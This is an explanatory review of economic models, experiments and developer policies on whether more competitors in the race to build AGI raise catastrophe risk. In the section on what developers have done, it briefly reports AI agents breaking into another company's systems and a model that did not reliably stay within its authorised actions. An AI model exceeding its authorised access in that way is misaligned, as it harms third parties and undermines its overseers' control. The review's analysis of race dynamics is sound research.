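*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

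*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that, above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can also improve safety when there are few firms, because they can put more into both speed and safety. A publicly funded project that put safety first could make private developers more cautious, even though it would add another developer to the race.

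Gan studies a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to catch up, but finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
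|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of the contest until three labs chose to use 50% of their computing power for capability research. The resulting figures are therefore not forecasts. The risk stops rising at four labs because the model reserves 5% of computing power for safety, which limits capability research to 95%. The model's explanation of why labs speed up is more useful than these figures.

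In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

nr + κ(n − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much each month's head start helps a lab to win, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. When the total hazard is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction rises from 0.050 with two labs to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four, so each lab is less willing to wait when there are more of them.

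Part of this increase comes from assuming that the total hazard at a given pace stays the same when labs join. Each lab then contributes a smaller share of the hazard and has less reason to slow down. Gan also tries assuming that each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The required reduction is then 0.075 with two labs, 0.083 with three, 0.080 with four and 0.075 with five. Five labs would therefore work at the same pace as two but create two and a half times as much total hazard.

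The number of labs also affects how the others respond when one slows down. Gan finds that when n labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each lab would have without it. This multiple is zero with two labs, three with three labs and eight with four. In Gan's example the prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it, so a slight slowdown by one lab would lead the other to slow down if there were two labs, have no effect on the others if there were three, and give them a reason to speed up if there were four.

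The number of labs would not matter if every lab immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities. No lab could get ahead, and each would take into account the whole danger that its research created. Gan finds that the labs would then choose the pace they would have agreed on together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are more optimistic about competitors who can see one another. In their model, two firms each keep advancing until they stop for good, and the danger lasts as long as either continues. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a certain point in every equilibrium. They explain that this argument extends to any number of firms, because a firm that stops can expect the others still advancing to see this and stop too.

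The stopping point can still move when more firms join. In one of the paper's examples, firms share the profits according to how advanced their technology is. If that example is extended to more firms, using parameters from the paper's illustrations, the latest stopping point rises from 3.5 units of progress with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.5 with ten. Each extra firm has less effect than the one before, and the latest stopping point approaches 4.7 as the number of firms grows.

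Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms may never stop if news of a rival's decision arrives too slowly, or if they doubt that the rival is rational enough to stop. They analyse these problems for two firms, but distrust could be harder to overcome among more firms. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of being determined to race forever, a firm with five rivals faces a 41% chance that at least one of them is.

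Some other models of AI races reveal little about the effect of adding developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two firms would slow down without government intervention. They are more likely to do so when safety research progresses faster or when going too fast is more dangerous, but the model doesn't vary the number of firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* states that its main result also holds for n players. The result therefore doesn't depend on having exactly two players, but it doesn't show that each additional player makes the race more dangerous.

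### People and language models in simulated races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that the player would lose everything after finishing first. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

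Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Players whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice were more likely to make one themselves, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest analysis. Those who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. It came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant only when Fernández Domingos and Han also accounted for each player's first choice.

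Every player had one opponent, so the experiment can't show what happens with more players. If people copy any unsafe choice they see, a larger group might become unsafe more quickly, because someone is more likely to make the first one. But an unsafe choice could have less influence when several other players choose the safe option. In the experiment, the possible loss also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

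In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar race with language models as the players and varied their number. The table shows how often two models made unsafe choices.

| Players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as players joined, and safety differed far more between the models than between group sizes. Pham and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a test of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer. When everyone chose safe development, for instance, each player gained 0.33 per round in a group of three, gained nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. Safe development was therefore less rewarding in larger groups for a reason unrelated to the players' chances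 of winning.

It is also unclear how well language models understand such games. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are some evidence of how these models respond to a description of a race, but weak evidence of how companies would behave in one.

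### How much first place is worth

*The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)*, a review of dangers from AI, argues that AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest to reach key capabilities first. If so, there is more reason to worry about having many developers.

AI development so far doesn't look much like a winner-take-all contest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks, so being first has not given any developer a lasting technical lead. In Gan's model, a seven-week head start over two evenly matched rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 36%.

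But frequent changes of lead also mean that the leading developers are close together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if everyone's capability is public, the most capable team takes its greatest risks when its rivals are close behind. Developers may also race when the winner doesn't take everything. The labs in Gan's model spend half their computing power on capabilities even though a one-year head start over two level rivals gives only a 55% chance of winning. And a future system that could greatly speed up AI research might make its developer's lead last much longer than past leads did.

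### What developers have said and done

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both refer to competitors. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system.

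Neither policy mentions the number of competitors, but both could become less protective as more join. A significant lead is harder to keep in a larger field of similar developers, because the gap between first and second tends to shrink. And if each rival independently has a 5% chance of releasing a high-risk system, the chance that at least one does is 10% with two rivals and 43% with eleven. However, a company may choose not to use the freedom that such a policy gives it.

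In 2026, both companies also slowed down while facing plenty of competition. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

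These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that competition keeps any developer from slowing down unless its rivals do. They are less informative about extreme gambles. OpenAI paused after its agents had caused trouble, so it had an immediate reason to act. A developer might pause in those circumstances and still accept a small chance of a much larger disaster of a kind that has never happened.

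Leading developers have also called for a slower race. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. After Amodei publicly called for slower development in September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

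Such calls don't show that competition has little effect on these companies, because a developer that felt forced to race would have good reason to want a rule that bound everyone. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

The companies have so far agreed to less than this. According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, better safety work can reduce the danger, but labs that feel safer also go faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

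### Laggards and the effect of entry

If developers that are behind were less careful, a larger field might be more dangerous because it would contain more of them. As with research races, this argument depends on whether those developers stay in the race and how far behind they are. The simulated races offer some support for the idea that players take more risks when they are behind, but none of the evidence here measures whether AI companies do.

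Such a measurement would be difficult. A developer with weaker models may run fewer safety tests because its models can do less harm, so counting tests would make it look more careless than it is. Counting incidents could make the leader look too careless, since its more capable systems may cause more trouble even if it takes more precautions. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. A fair comparison would have to look at how developers treated models of similar capability, including how long each developer tested its models and what problems it was willing to release them with.

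No study discussed here isolates the effect of a new developer entering the market. The models are built on assumptions about what entry changes, and their results depend on whether newcomers bring their own resources and dangers or divide up the existing ones. The experiment with people kept the number of players fixed, and the experiment with language models changed the payoffs along with the number of players. In the industry, developers have entered while the technology was improving and safety policies were changing, so a company that became less careful after a rival appeared might have done so anyway.

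Experimenters could separate these effects better by varying the number of players while keeping the payoffs for safe and unsafe choices the same, and by giving one player a fixed lead in some races. To study extreme gambles, they would also need to make some losses fall on people outside the race.
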